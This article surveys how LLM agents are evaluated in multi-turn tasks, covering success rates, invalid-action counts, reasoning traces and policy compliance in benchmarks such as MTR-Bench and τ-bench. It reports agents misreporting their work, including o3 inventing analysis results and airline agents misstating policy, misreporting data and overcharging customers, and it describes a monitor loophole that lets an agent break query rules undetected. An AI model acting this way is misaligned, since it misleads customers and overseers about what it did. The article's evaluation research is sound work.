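# Evaluating LLM agents in multi-turn interactive tasks: instruction compliance, reasoning process and outcome

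## An interactive episode and the three things measured in it

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) repeatedly takes an action in some environment and reads the result before acting again. Such agents book flights, repair software, browse the web and play games. Researchers evaluate them on tasks with a known goal, usually by the success rate, the share of attempts that reach the goal. Some evaluations also measure instruction compliance, which is how closely the agent kept to the rules of the task, and the reasoning process, which is the thinking the agent wrote down on its way to an answer. The three results can differ widely within a single attempt, even in a puzzle with six players.

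### How an episode runs

An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task. It starts with a prompt that explains the task. The agent can't see part of the environment's condition, or *state*, such as a password or the walls of a maze. In each *turn*, the agent writes an output that contains an action, and the environment returns feedback, which usually reveals a little of the hidden state. The episode ends when the agent succeeds, fails or reaches the turn limit.

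*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early collection of eight test environments for LLM agents, models this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, and the agent observes only part of it and picks an action. The state and the action together determine how likely each next state is. Since the agent cannot see the full state, it must choose its action based on the *history*, which is everything it has observed and done so far (*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, 2026).

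Such a model represents the turn limit as a finite horizon. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a simple example with a horizon of 20 steps. At each step, the agent must write either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating ends the episode immediately with a payoff of 1, while waiting through all 20 steps gives a payoff of 2.

An LLM produces text, so a program called the *monitor* has to parse that text into an action. The monitor also applies the task's rules, returns feedback and ends the episode. A *format error* is an output that the monitor cannot parse as an action. An *illegal action* parses correctly, but the rules forbid it in the current state, such as moving a knight off the chessboard. Either one counts as an *invalid action*; *DORA Explorer* (2026) marks a model's text as invalid if it is unparsable or infeasible. Liu and colleagues list the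 two separately, as invalid format and invalid action, among the ways an episode can end. The others are running out of turns, exceeding the amount of text the model can take in, and finishing normally.

The *trajectory* is the full record of an episode, including its reasoning, actions and replies. Anthropic's developer guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls an episode a "trial" and treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms. It also distinguishes the record from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An *outcome score* measures whether, or how far, the agent reached the goal by the end of the episode.

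### The loop in MTR-Bench

Li, Bao and colleagues (2025) took all three measurements on the same episodes in *MTR-Bench*, a benchmark, or fixed collection of tasks with scoring rules. They made its 40 tasks by rewriting puzzles meant for people so that the agent has to find something out over several turns. Of these puzzles, 32 come from Codeforces, a website for programming contests, and eight from the *New York Times*. The tasks are sorted into four classes of ten.

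- **Information Probing.** The agent must discover a fixed secret by asking questions. In Find the Impostors it works out which players are impostors by asking about them three at a time.
- **Dynamic Adaptation.** The answer changes as the episode goes on, by a rule that the agent knows. In Password Breaker every wrong guess alters the password.
- **State Operation.** The environment has a hidden mechanism. In Maze Navigation the left and right buttons may be swapped, and so may up and down, and the agent learns this only by pressing them.
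- **Strategic Gaming.** The agent plays against an opponent, as in Knight Battle, where two knights hunt each other across a chessboard.

Each of the 40 tasks has three difficulty levels with 30 instances per level, for a total of 3,600 instances. A parameter *n* sets the difficulty. In Find the Impostors, *n* is the number of players (6, 9 or 12).

Three programs run the evaluation. The *generator* takes a task's template and a value of *n* and produces a problem for the agent and a goal state for the monitor. For Find the Impostors, it draws a random string of zeros and ones, one digit per player, with 0 for an impostor. It redraws the string if fewer than a third or more than two thirds of the players are impostors, or if it has used that string before.

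Then the agent and the monitor take turns. At turn *i* the monitor extracts the query from the agent's output and uses it, together with the previous state, to compute a reply and a new state. The episode ends if the new state matches the goal or *i* has reached the limit. Otherwise the monitor sends its reply to the agent, whose next prompt contains the original problem and the whole history. Li and colleagues set the limit at 15 turns. They report that accuracy on many tasks levelled off at around ten turns, and that beyond 15 the accumulated history often overflowed the models' context. They describe the monitor as deterministic, which is true for the puzzles but not quite for the games, where the opponent picks its moves at random.

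After the episode ends, the *evaluator* receives the trajectory. It checks the outcome, counts the invalid actions, and passes the agent's written reasoning to another LLM, which counts four kinds of reasoning step, including planning. This written reasoning is available because the prompts require the agent to explain itself before every action. A *reasoning trace* is the text, visible to evaluators, that a model writes before an action.

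None of this needs human graders, because the agent and monitor exchange short, rigid formulas and a few lines of code can check any action. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, the benchmark cannot assess reasoning within an ordinary conversation.

### One episode with six players

Suppose that players 1 to 4 are impostors and players 5 and 6 are honest "crewmates". The generator's string is 000011. The agent knows that there are six players and that between two and four of them are impostors. It may ask about any three players. The prompt defines the replies: 0 means that the three include more impostors than crewmates, 1 means that they do not, and -1 means that the query was invalid. (The main text of Li and colleagues' paper gives 0 and 1 the opposite meanings, but their pseudocode for the monitor agrees with the prompt, and the prompt is what the agent reads.)

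On its first turn, the agent writes "My Query: 1,2,3" and the monitor returns 0, which means most of those three are impostors. The agent then writes "My Query: 4, 5, 6" and gets -1 because the spaces after the commas don't fit the monitor's pattern. It resends the query as "My Query: 4,5,6" and the monitor returns 1, so most of that group are crewmates. On turn four, the agent writes "My Answer: 1,2,3,4", which matches the secret, and the episode ends.

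By outcome, this is a success, and it counts towards the success rate exactly as much as any other.

The *invalid rate*, the share of turns that contain an invalid action, measures compliance. Here one turn in four does, so the rate is 25%. The invalid turn had a format error, but the query itself was legal, and the agent got its reply one turn later.

The reasoning takes more work to score. An answer to a puzzle like this has support when the feedback rules out every alternative, so the thing to count is how many alternatives were left. *Query Your Way Out* (2026), a benchmark of question-asking puzzles, begins each episode with a candidate set that holds everything the target could be. The same bookkeeping works here. There are 15 ways to choose two impostors from six players, 20 ways to choose three and 15 ways to choose four, so the agent starts with 50 candidates. The reply to "1,2,3"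 means that at least two of players 1 to 3 are impostors, and 25 of the 50 fit that. The rejected query removes nothing. The reply to "4,5,6" means that at most one of players 4 to 6 is an impostor, and that leaves these:

| Impostors among players 1–3 | Impostors among players 4–6 | Assignments that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
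| | **Total** | **16** |

Every row adds up to between two and four impostors, so the limit on the total rules out none of them. The correct assignment is one of the three in the bottom row. Because the generator draws its secrets at random, all 16 assignments are equally likely, and the agent's guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

No reasoning could have derived that answer from those replies. A trace might still show an evaluator whether the agent understood its position. An agent that writes "sixteen possibilities remain, I will gamble" understands that it is guessing, while one that writes "therefore player 4 must be the last impostor" mistakes a guess for a deduction. The agent had used only three of its 15 turns. Each valid reply is a 0 or a 1, so it needed at least four more queries to be sure of identifying one candidate among 16, and it had enough turns left to make them.

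An agent could also have won this episode by copying an answer from the prompt. The prompt for Find the Impostors includes a short demonstration of how to play, which ends with "My Answer: 1,2,3,4", the correct answer here. That answer doesn't fit the demonstration's own feedback, in which a query about players 3, 4 and 5 returns 1. A reply of 1 means that crewmates outnumber impostors among the three, which is impossible if players 3 and 4 are both impostors.

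### What a success rate leaves out

A second agent makes no format errors, keeps asking until only one candidate remains, and then names it. Its success rate on this instance is the same as the first agent's. Over many instances the second agent would succeed more often, since a guess at 1 in 16 usually fails, but how many instances it takes to see the difference depends on how often guesses succeed in the task.

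Find the Impostors is fairly easy to pass by guessing at its easiest level. Li and colleagues argue that the chance of solving this class of task in a single turn is infinitesimal, and give the example of a four-letter word, which a random guess hits about once in 457,000 tries. But with six players, a blind guess at the impostors is right once in 50. A wrong answer uses up only a turn, because the monitor ends the episode early only for a correct one, so an agent that asked nothing and submitted 15 different answers would succeed 30% of the time. That rate drops to about 3.6% with nine players, where there are 420 possible assignments, and to about 0.4% with twelve, where there are 3,498. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 3 for this weakness, on which a task earns a 2 if uninformed guessing passes at least 10% of the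 time. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), whose puzzles allow 20 rounds of questions and answers, tested for it directly by having models answer from the opening story alone, and every model scored 0%.

Lucky successes also occur outside toy puzzles. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), each visible prompt has two hidden completions that the model cannot tell apart, one that makes its answer right and one that makes it wrong. Across 64 cases in which the model needed more evidence, an automatic check caught 21 unsupported final claims, of which ten were wrong and eleven were right. An outcome score would fail the ten and pass the eleven, though the models had done the same thing in both. *AgentLens* (2026) graded how software-repair agents worked as well as whether their patches were correct, and identified 122 "Lucky Passes", patches that passed the tests despite a poor process. Many came from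 agents that found a fix through repeated, barely coherent attempts, or that made a partial fix whose flaws the tests were too weak to catch. One model, Opus 4.6, had a pass rate of 77.3% and a lucky rate of 18.7%. The weight such figures deserve depends on how well the process was graded, which is harder to get right than running tests.

Failures have causes that are at least as varied. In Find the Impostors, an agent can fail because it puts spaces after its commas fifteen times in a row, because it asks good questions but too slowly and runs out of turns, or because it draws a false conclusion from good feedback and never revisits it. Each problem needs a different fix. *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of reasoning from evidence to explanations, adds that a wrong answer does not show whether the model never thought of the right hypothesis or considered it and chose another.

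The clearest evidence on failures comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, which covers 6,390 episodes of agents built on nine models attempting 71 hacking exercises. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Two agents called a tool on fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a call on every turn. A pass rate counts all of these failures as a lack of skill, though some may have had little to do with skill. *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 250 sources and concluded that existing frameworks measure task completion effectively but generally lack a detailed analysis of how agents fail.

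## Counting invalid actions

Most evaluations add format errors and illegal actions together and report a single invalid rate. This rate depends a good deal on how programmers wrote the monitor, the program that does the counting, and two reasonable monitors can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

### Format errors, illegal actions and losing moves

In Knight Battle, one of the MTR-Bench games, the agent moves a white knight by writing two coordinates, as in "My Move: 3 4". Writing "My Move: 3,4" is a format error because the monitor requires a space between the numbers. "My Move: 9 9" parses, but the action is illegal because an eight-by-eight board has no such square. A move to a square that the black knight attacks may lose the game on black's next turn, but it is legal, so this mistake belongs in the outcome score and not in the count of invalid actions.

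Strong models now lose far more often through legal moves than through invalid ones, at least when they can see which moves are legal. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) tested 12 models against an engine on 119 Chinese chess endgames, in all of which the model's side could force checkmate. When given the board and a list of legal moves, the models forfeited about 2.7% of 4,284 games through invalid or missing commands and lost 3,124 (73%) through legal play. In endgames where the engine threatened checkmate in one move, 23.8% of games ended at once because the model's first move was legal but didn't stop the checkmate.

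Agents that call external programs, or *tools*, can fail in the same way. A tool call has to fit a *schema*, which specifies the fields the call must contain and the type of value in each. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) changed one argument in an agent's first tool call to a wrong value that still fitted the schema. In 376 runs where the agent made at least one call and every call passed validation, giving an invalid rate of zero, the share of wrong final answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

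### Finish reasons and grounding accuracy

AgentBench, from 2023, assigns each episode one *finish reason*. Its figures describe 27 models that are long out of date, but they show how much the cause of failure varied with the environment. These are the shares for five of the eight environments, in per cent:

| Environment | Invalid format | Invalid action | Out of turns | Finished normally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
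| Database | 53.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 37.9 |
| Card game | 38.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 51.2 |
| Household tasks | 0.0 | 64.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 |
| Web shopping | 17.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 54.9 |
| Knowledge graph | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.9 | 30.1 |

Liu and colleagues attribute both kinds of invalid ending mainly to poor instruction following. For the database figure, they also cite the monitor, which checked the format strictly and gave the agent no second try. They suspect the required format was close to one in the models' training data, and that the models reverted to the familiar version. In the household tasks, the agent has to choose from many options at each turn, and models often wrote an action that was not among them.

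A finish reason records only how an episode ended. If a monitor allows retries, an agent can make a dozen format errors, correct them all and still count as having finished normally. The models may therefore have made errors even where the table shows zero.

*AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts individual actions instead. Its *grounding accuracy* is the percentage of an agent's actions that are valid, which equals 100% minus the invalid rate per action. Both format errors and illegal actions count as invalid. When an agent tries an action outside the valid set, the environment returns an error message and the episode continues.

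Under that rule, an agent can do well even if most of its actions are invalid. ScienceWorld is a text simulation with tasks such as measuring the melting point of orange juice. GPT-4 completed 52.2% of the tasks there, more than any other model, although its grounding accuracy (the share of its actions that were valid) was 22.8%. Lemur-70b's grounding accuracy was more than twice as high, at 47.8%, but it completed only 5.6% of the tasks. In Jericho, a set of text adventures, 16 of the 17 models scored above 96% for grounding accuracy, but only GPT-4 completed more than a tenth of the tasks. Valid actions were easy to produce there, so grounding accuracy was of little use for comparing the models.

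### MTR-Bench's formula and its pseudocode

Li and colleagues define MTR-Bench's invalid rate as

IR = N_V / N

N is the number of interactions, and N_V is the number in which the agent did something invalid. An "interaction" could be a turn or a whole episode. For two tasks, pseudocode in the paper's appendix shows that it is a turn, because it divides the number of invalid turns by the number of turns in the episode. The pseudocode doesn't show how the paper combines episodes. If an agent has one invalid turn out of two in one episode and none out of 15 in another, averaging the two episodes' rates gives 25%, while pooling their 17 turns gives 5.9%.

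The appendix gives pseudocode for four of the 40 tasks, and each one defines "invalid" differently. The released code may differ from the pseudocode.

In Find the Impostors, the prompt gives the query format as "My Query: a, b, c", with spaces after the commas, but the sample dialogue below it has "My Query: 1,2,3", without spaces. The prompt tells the agent to format its responses "exactly as shown above", even though the two versions differ. The monitor's pattern accepts only the version without spaces, so an agent that copies the format line gets an error. The format error in the six-player episode was of this kind.

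Spaces in the final answer could cause a more serious error, because the pattern for answers matches even a single number. If the code applies the pattern as Python's usual search function would, the monitor parses "My Answer: 1, 2, 3, 4" as an accusation against player 1 alone and marks the correct answer wrong. The invalid rate does not count this error.

The same monitor also accepts queries that the rules forbid. The three players in a query must be different, but the pattern checks only for three numbers, so "1,1,1" passes. If the program counts player 1 three times (the notation leaves this open), the agent can tell from the reply whether player 1 is an impostor. It could test twelve players in twelve queries and give the answer on turn 13, within the limit of 15. Legal strategies also need at least twelve queries to guarantee an answer, since eleven yes-or-no replies can separate only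 2,048 of the 3,498 possibilities. An agent could therefore break the rules on nearly every turn and still finish with a perfect success rate and an invalid rate of zero.

In Password Breaker, the monitor returns "Invalid" both for a guess it cannot parse and for a number outside the permitted range, so an evaluator can separate format errors from illegal actions only by going back to the agent's text.

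When the agent hits an obstacle in the maze, the monitor returns "-1 -1 You lose!" and the evaluator counts the move as invalid. The agent may not have meant to go that way, since the controls may be swapped. The evaluator does not count a step off the grid, although that looks more like an illegal action because the monitor cancels the move.

In Knight Battle, the evaluator stops at the first invalid move and records a loss. Four errors in ten turns would give an invalid rate of 40% in Find the Impostors, but the Knight Battle evaluator would detect only the first. If the pseudocode were run as written, it would miss that one too, because it checks for the exact message "Invalid move", while the monitor sends "Invalid knight move" or "Invalid format". The evaluators for Knight Battle and the maze also return an invalid rate that the pseudocode never computes.

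The paper's prose is also inconsistent about whether the rate includes illegal moves. The main text includes them, giving out-of-bounds moves in Knight Battle as an example, and says the rate therefore reflects basic reasoning as well as instruction following. Appendix K, which sorts 50 failed episodes by cause, treats the rate as a measure of "simple formatting errors" and puts illegal moves in a separate category beyond what the rate measures. Its example, "My Move: 9 9", is also an out-of-bounds move in Knight Battle.

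Li and colleagues found higher invalid rates in smaller models than in larger ones, and lower rates in reasoning models than in others. Distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model, had higher rates than the original versions. They suggest that distillation may make a model less stable over many turns. The same monitors checked all the models, so the general pattern is probably sound, though a model that habitually puts spaces after commas would have had a higher invalid rate than its skill warranted. The rate doesn't show whether the distilled models had trouble with the format or with the rules, which a developer would want to know.

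### Strict and lenient parsers

A strict parser makes sense if the software that will read the agent's output is just as strict. Otherwise it may fail an agent for something that one line of code could repair. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) examines this problem in JSON, a common format for structured data. A single validity rate does not distinguish between a model that wrote no JSON, one that returned the schema instead of filling it in, and one that wrote a correct object inside the markers that display text as code. A lenient parser would remove those markers and read the object.

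Success rates can depend heavily on how invalid actions are scored. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) varied how a set of tools appeared to the model. When one version merged the separate tools into one, models often kept calling the original tools by name, and the usual monitor rejected those calls. Rescoring the episodes with every invalid call executed as the original tool call it decoded to raised the success rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B by 69 percentage points and that of Qwen2.5-14B by 15. Much of the apparent inability to do the task was a failure to use the new names.

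Leniency did not always help. With a different version of the tools, Qwen2.5-14B scored 13 points higher when the monitor rejected its invalid calls and let it try again. A rejection gives the agent a chance to reconsider the call, which it doesn't get with a lenient monitor.

### Turns, episodes and the price of an error

Suppose two agents play ten episodes each, with a limit of 15 turns per episode. Agent A gets the format wrong on the first turn of every episode, reads the error message, and completes the task in nine more turns without a mistake. Agent B completes eight episodes in ten turns each, without a mistake. In the other two, it repeats the same malformed output until the turns run out.

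Agent A has 10 invalid turns out of 100 (10%) and agent B has 30 out of 110 (27%), so A is more compliant by turn. B is much more compliant by episode, because only 20% of its episodes contain an invalid action, compared with 100% of A's.

Now suppose that the monitor ends an episode as a loss at the first invalid action. The agents behave just as before, but the figures change:

| After an invalid action | Invalid turns, A | Invalid turns, B | Successes, A | Successes, B |
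|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent retries and has used up a turn | 10 of 100 (10%) | 30 of 110 (27%) | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| The episode ends as a loss | 10 of 10 (100%) | 2 of 82 (2%) | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The rankings by invalid turns and by success both reverse. An evaluator might also abort the spoiled episodes and exclude them from the success rate. Agent B would then have a perfect score and agent A would have no score, so such an evaluation also needs to report the played rate, the share of episodes that were not aborted.

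Published evaluations treat invalid actions differently. In Find the Impostors, an error uses up one of the agent's turns, while in AgentBench's database task it ended the episode. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) gave a model three attempts to produce a valid action before it lost the game. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of a card game, the program replaced an illegal move with a random legal one without giving the agent another attempt, so the game continued with a move the agent did not choose.

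When a model retries after an invalid action, one error can lead to the next, so a single misunderstanding can be counted many times. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, tested eight very small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, on three board games and puzzles. Showing the models a record of the failed move and the error message made them more likely, on average, to choose the same move again. This held for illegal moves but not for legal losing ones. Telling the models not to repeat themselves had no effect. When software blocked the exact move that had failed, the models stopped repeating it but kept making illegal moves.

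Larger models vary widely in how often they recover from rejected actions. In a version of the Chinese chess test without board updates, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 recovered from fewer than 5% of their rejected actions. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen 3.7 Max recovered from at least 88%. An evaluation without retries would not measure this difference, though an agent's usefulness may depend on it.

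### When the whole submission is invalid

Some tasks check the format only at the end. *IDA-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 25 data-analysis tasks in which another LLM played the user and issued instructions step by step. The agent had to write its predictions to a file, and it succeeded by matching or beating a human analyst's result. If the scoring program could not evaluate the file, the whole episode counted as an invalid submission.

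The paper sorts the causes into five groups:

- The agent created no file, often because it had hallucinated the work.
- The file had the wrong type of value, such as numbers where the task called for "yes" or "no".
- The code took too long, or the conversation ran out of rounds.
- The file had extra columns or misspelled column names.
- Something else went wrong, as when an agent ignored an error message.

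Only the wrong types and the faulty columns are format errors in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's o3 produced a valid file in 12% of its runs, and wrote about one piece of code per run, while most of the other agents wrote seven or more. In some runs it summarised an analysis it had never carried out and made up the numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes failed because it asked the user to confirm each step until it had used up all 30 rounds. The invalid rate doesn't distinguish between inventing results and asking too many questions.

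The choice of denominator changes the models' ranking here too. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 24% of all runs and o3 in 4%. Among valid submissions alone, o3 leads 33% to 25%, but it had only three valid submissions, one of which succeeded.

### What a list of legal moves changes

Invalid actions could still dominate results in 2025, as a chess study by Kolasani and colleagues shows. Each of 44 models played 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. The models could request the board and a list of legal moves at any time, but instruction errors still ended 71.9% of the games played by models without special training in reasoning and 24.4% of those played by reasoning models. Almost every loss was a forfeit, since the random opponent checkmated the non-reasoning models in only 2.8% of games and the reasoning models in none.

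*LUDOBENCH* (2026) gives models single positions from the board game Ludo and a description of the rules. The illegal-move rate was below 1% for DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku, 4% for Qwen-Plus, 10% for Gemma-3-12B and about 40% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Qwen-2.5-7B made no illegal moves after rolling a six, when the choice was between bringing out a new piece and moving one already on the board. Its illegal moves came from positions where the legal moves were harder to work out.

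Many environments list the valid actions, so the model doesn't have to work them out. *AutoHarness* (2026) prints a standard chess prompt in two versions, one with the valid moves listed under the board and one without the list. With the list, a model can avoid illegal moves by copying from it, even if it doesn't know how a bishop moves. In *Alpha-Kitten*, where the models also had a list, Gemma-4-31B named an illegal move 21 times in 135,319 decisions and Qwen3-30B never did, but neither played well. The prompt explained the rule behind one of the strongest moves in the game, yet Gemma used that move on only 3.7% of the relevant turns and Qwen on 0.6%, compared with 31.9% for agents trained on the game.

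Chai and colleagues ran their Chinese chess test with and without such help. In the "blindfold" version the model saw the board once, at the start, and then had to keep track of it from the moves. These are the percentages of games that some of the models forfeited through invalid or missing commands:

| Model | With board and legal moves | Blindfold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
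| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 25.5 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 1.1 | 93.8 |

Qwen 3.7 Max looks by far the worst in one column but respectable in the other. It also won more games than most of the models despite forfeiting a quarter of its games, so forfeits are a poor guide to playing strength.

A misleading prompt caused some of the failures in the blindfold column, so the column doesn't measure memory alone. The prompt described the normal opening position of Chinese chess, but the game began from an endgame, which the first message displayed. Of the first-turn moves that the monitor rejected, 70.5% were illegal in the actual position but would have been legal in the normal opening. Many models had apparently used the position described in the prompt. Chai and colleagues repeated the test with one consistent prompt, on positions that the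 models had solved before. GPT-5.5 won 38.1% of these games without board updates and tools and 39.7% with them, compared with 9.5% on the same positions under the original blindfold prompt.

### What structured output changes

Developers can also prevent format errors with *constrained decoding*. An LLM writes text one small piece, or *token*, at a time, and software blocks any token that would break the schema, so the finished output always parses. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that five small models produced valid output between 78.6% and 92.9% of the time without this method and 100% of the time with it. The method prevented errors such as a missing field or a price written as text instead of a number, but it did not prevent models from misreading instructions.

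An ordinary schema also cannot prevent most illegal actions. It can require a knight's move to be two numbers from 1 to 8, but whether the move is legal depends on where the knight stands, which changes during the game. A programmer would have to rebuild the schema from the current list of legal moves every turn.

Constrained decoding doesn't improve accuracy when a model already gets the format right. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested it on version 4 of BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark. The Llama and Mistral models tested already produced valid calls every time, and adding the schema changed the share of correct calls by 0.0 percentage points.

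The software around a model can also cause failures that are not the model's fault. In the tests for *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset for extracting information from web pages, a Claude model's structured-output service rejected at least 8.9% of calls because of their schemas. Among calls whose schema was either accepted or rejected, the rejection rate rose from 4.5% for the simplest schemas to 91% for the most complex. An earlier report of the same run put the overall rate at 62% because it included calls rejected for exceeding a rate limit.

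In some tests, models gave fewer correct answers when the output format was enforced. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) compared small models that were only asked for JSON with the same models under a schema that allowed nothing but the answer. With the schema, valid output rose from 61.5% to 100%, but correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Many of the correct answers given without the schema were in malformed JSON that a program could not have used. Subtracting the outputs that were valid but wrong leaves about 12% that were both valid and correct without the schema, and about 11% with it. Reducing the invalid rate from 38.5% to zero therefore did not make the models more useful.

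## Compliance with policies the environment does not enforce

A tool call can parse, fit its schema and run without an error, but still break the agent's instructions. Suppose a shop tells its agent to get the customer's confirmation before issuing a refund. If the refund tool doesn't check for confirmation, it returns the same result whether or not the agent asked. The invalid rate doesn't count this error, because a monitor can only apply the rules programmed into it. Measuring how well an agent follows a *policy*, the written rules its operator gives it, requires other methods.

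### The final database in τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around such policies. The agent works in customer service for an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). It has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. A second LLM plays the customer from a script that the agent can't see, and ends the episode by writing a stop marker.

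The tools enforce part of the policy. For example, they reject a payment method that isn't on the customer's profile. The agent alone is responsible for following other rules. The airline's free baggage allowance varies with membership and cabin class, but the booking tool charges for however many bags the agent specifies.

After the episode, a program compares the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed, such as a price. The score is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues wrote the customers' scripts so that the policy should allow only one final database, which lets a program replace a human grader.

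In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves more money. The correct outcome is a return of the bottle, and the agent must also tell her the two amounts involved. The policy requires the agent to get her confirmation before processing the return. However, an agent that gives the amounts and processes the return scores 1 whether or not it asks first, because the final database is the same. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap and give an unconfirmed return as their example.

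Breaking a policy lowers the score only if it changes the final state of the database. The airline forbids cancelling a basic economy ticket more than 24 hours after booking. If an agent cancels one anyway, the reservation is marked "cancelled" in the final database but active in the correct one, so the agent scores 0.

Yao and colleagues also removed the policy from the prompt to see how much the agents relied on it. The success rate of GPT-4o, their best model, fell from 33.2% to 10.8% in the airline tasks but only from 61.2% to 56.8% in the retail tasks. Common sense was enough for most of its retail successes, so passing a retail task was weak evidence that the agent had followed the written rules.

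### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for the breaches that the final database doesn't reveal. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation (PAE), scores τ-bench episodes on four axes:

- Utility is the benchmark's own success score.
- Efficiency covers turns, time, text length and tool calls, including redundant ones.
- Interaction quality is about the customer's experience: how much the customer had to write, whether the agent was polite and protected personal data, whether it respected the customer's stated wishes, and whether it answered every direct question.
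- Procedural integrity is about whether the agent's actions and statements agree with the policy and the data.

To score integrity, PAE separates the agent's actions into reads, writes and messages, and compares them with the policy and the tools' replies. Take a customer who wants to move a $200 flight to another date, under a policy that sets a $50 fee. There are four comparisons:

- *Policy compliance* compares actions with the policy. Changing the booking before the customer confirms would fail.
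- *Policy faithfulness* compares statements about the policy with its text. Quoting a $100 fee would fail.
- *Data faithfulness* compares statements with the tools' replies. Giving the fare as $150 would fail.
- *Execution consistency* compares statements with actions. Announcing a change that the agent never made would fail.

Each comparison gives a 1 or a 0 for the whole episode, and so do the two interaction checks on the customer's wishes and questions. PAE then multiplies all six by the success score:

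U′ = U × (compliance × policy faithfulness × data faithfulness × consistency) × (wishes × questions)

If any factor is zero, the product is zero. An episode with U = 1 and U′ = 0 is a *corrupt success*, meaning the agent reached the goal but violated a policy or procedure. The gate omits politeness, privacy and the use of the right account because all three models had perfect scores on them.

GPT-5 is the judge for the six checks. It receives the policy, the task's correct answer and the full transcript, and must identify the turn where each failure occurred. Each model attempted every task four times. The last column below is the drop in the success rate divided by the original rate.

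| Model and domain | Success rate | After the gate | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral scores higher than Kimi when completions that violate a policy count as successes, and lower when they don't. GPT-5 completed 58% of the retail tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% in all four without any violation.

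Cao and colleagues checked the judge in two ways. For errors involving unnecessary or forbidden calls, a program compared the agent's calls with the task's list of expected ones and confirmed about 90% of the errors. For the other kinds of error, a manual check confirmed 134 of a random sample of 150. Both checks covered only errors that the judge reported, so neither shows how many it missed. GPT-5 also judged its own episodes and had the lowest corrupt share, so a different judge would make the comparison between models more convincing.

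### The 131 flagged episodes

Cao and colleagues then read all 131 airline episodes that the judge had flagged as corrupt successes. They agreed with it on 124. The seven false alarms included a correct refusal that the judge had misread as an approval. One episode can contain several violations, and these are the counts by kind:

| Violation | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| An action or offer broke the policy | 13 | 14 | 23 |
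| The agent misstated the policy | 11 | 22 | 25 |
| The agent misreported data | 2 | 8 | 27 |
| Claims and actions did not match | 7 | 1 | 14 |
| The agent neglected the customer's wishes or questions | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| **Total** | **37** | **46** | **95** |

Only 50 of the 178 violations are policy-breaking actions or offers. About two thirds are false statements about the policy, the data or the agent's own actions, and such statements do not change the database.

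Some of these statements would have cost the customer money. Mistral told one customer that an upgrade would cost $69 more, got his agreement, and charged him $209. The task called for the upgrade, so the final database was correct. In another episode, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, then described her as a Gold member in its note to a human agent. The final database was again correct, because the task required no changes to it.

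Other agents passed because the conversation ended before they could take a prohibited action. One task tests whether the agent will refuse to cancel a non-refundable ticket for a customer with a family emergency. Mistral invented a replacement flight, then agreed to cancel the ticket and issue a $100 certificate that the policy didn't provide for. The simulated customer confirmed and wrote the stop marker in the same message, which ended the conversation before Mistral could cancel the ticket. Mistral scored 1 because the reservation was unchanged.

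GPT-5 handled the same request much better. It refused the cancellation and offered a new booking for $186, which the policy allowed. The stop marker cut this episode off too, and it also scored 1. If GPT-5 had been able to make the booking, the database would have differed from the expected one and the score would have been 0. (The episode does contain a real violation, since GPT-5 had earlier transferred the customer to a human after she refused a transfer.)

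The gate gives every violation the same weight. Charging $209 after agreeing on $69 disqualifies an episode, but so does failing to mention that customers may upgrade the cabin when saying that basic economy tickets can't be modified. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk.

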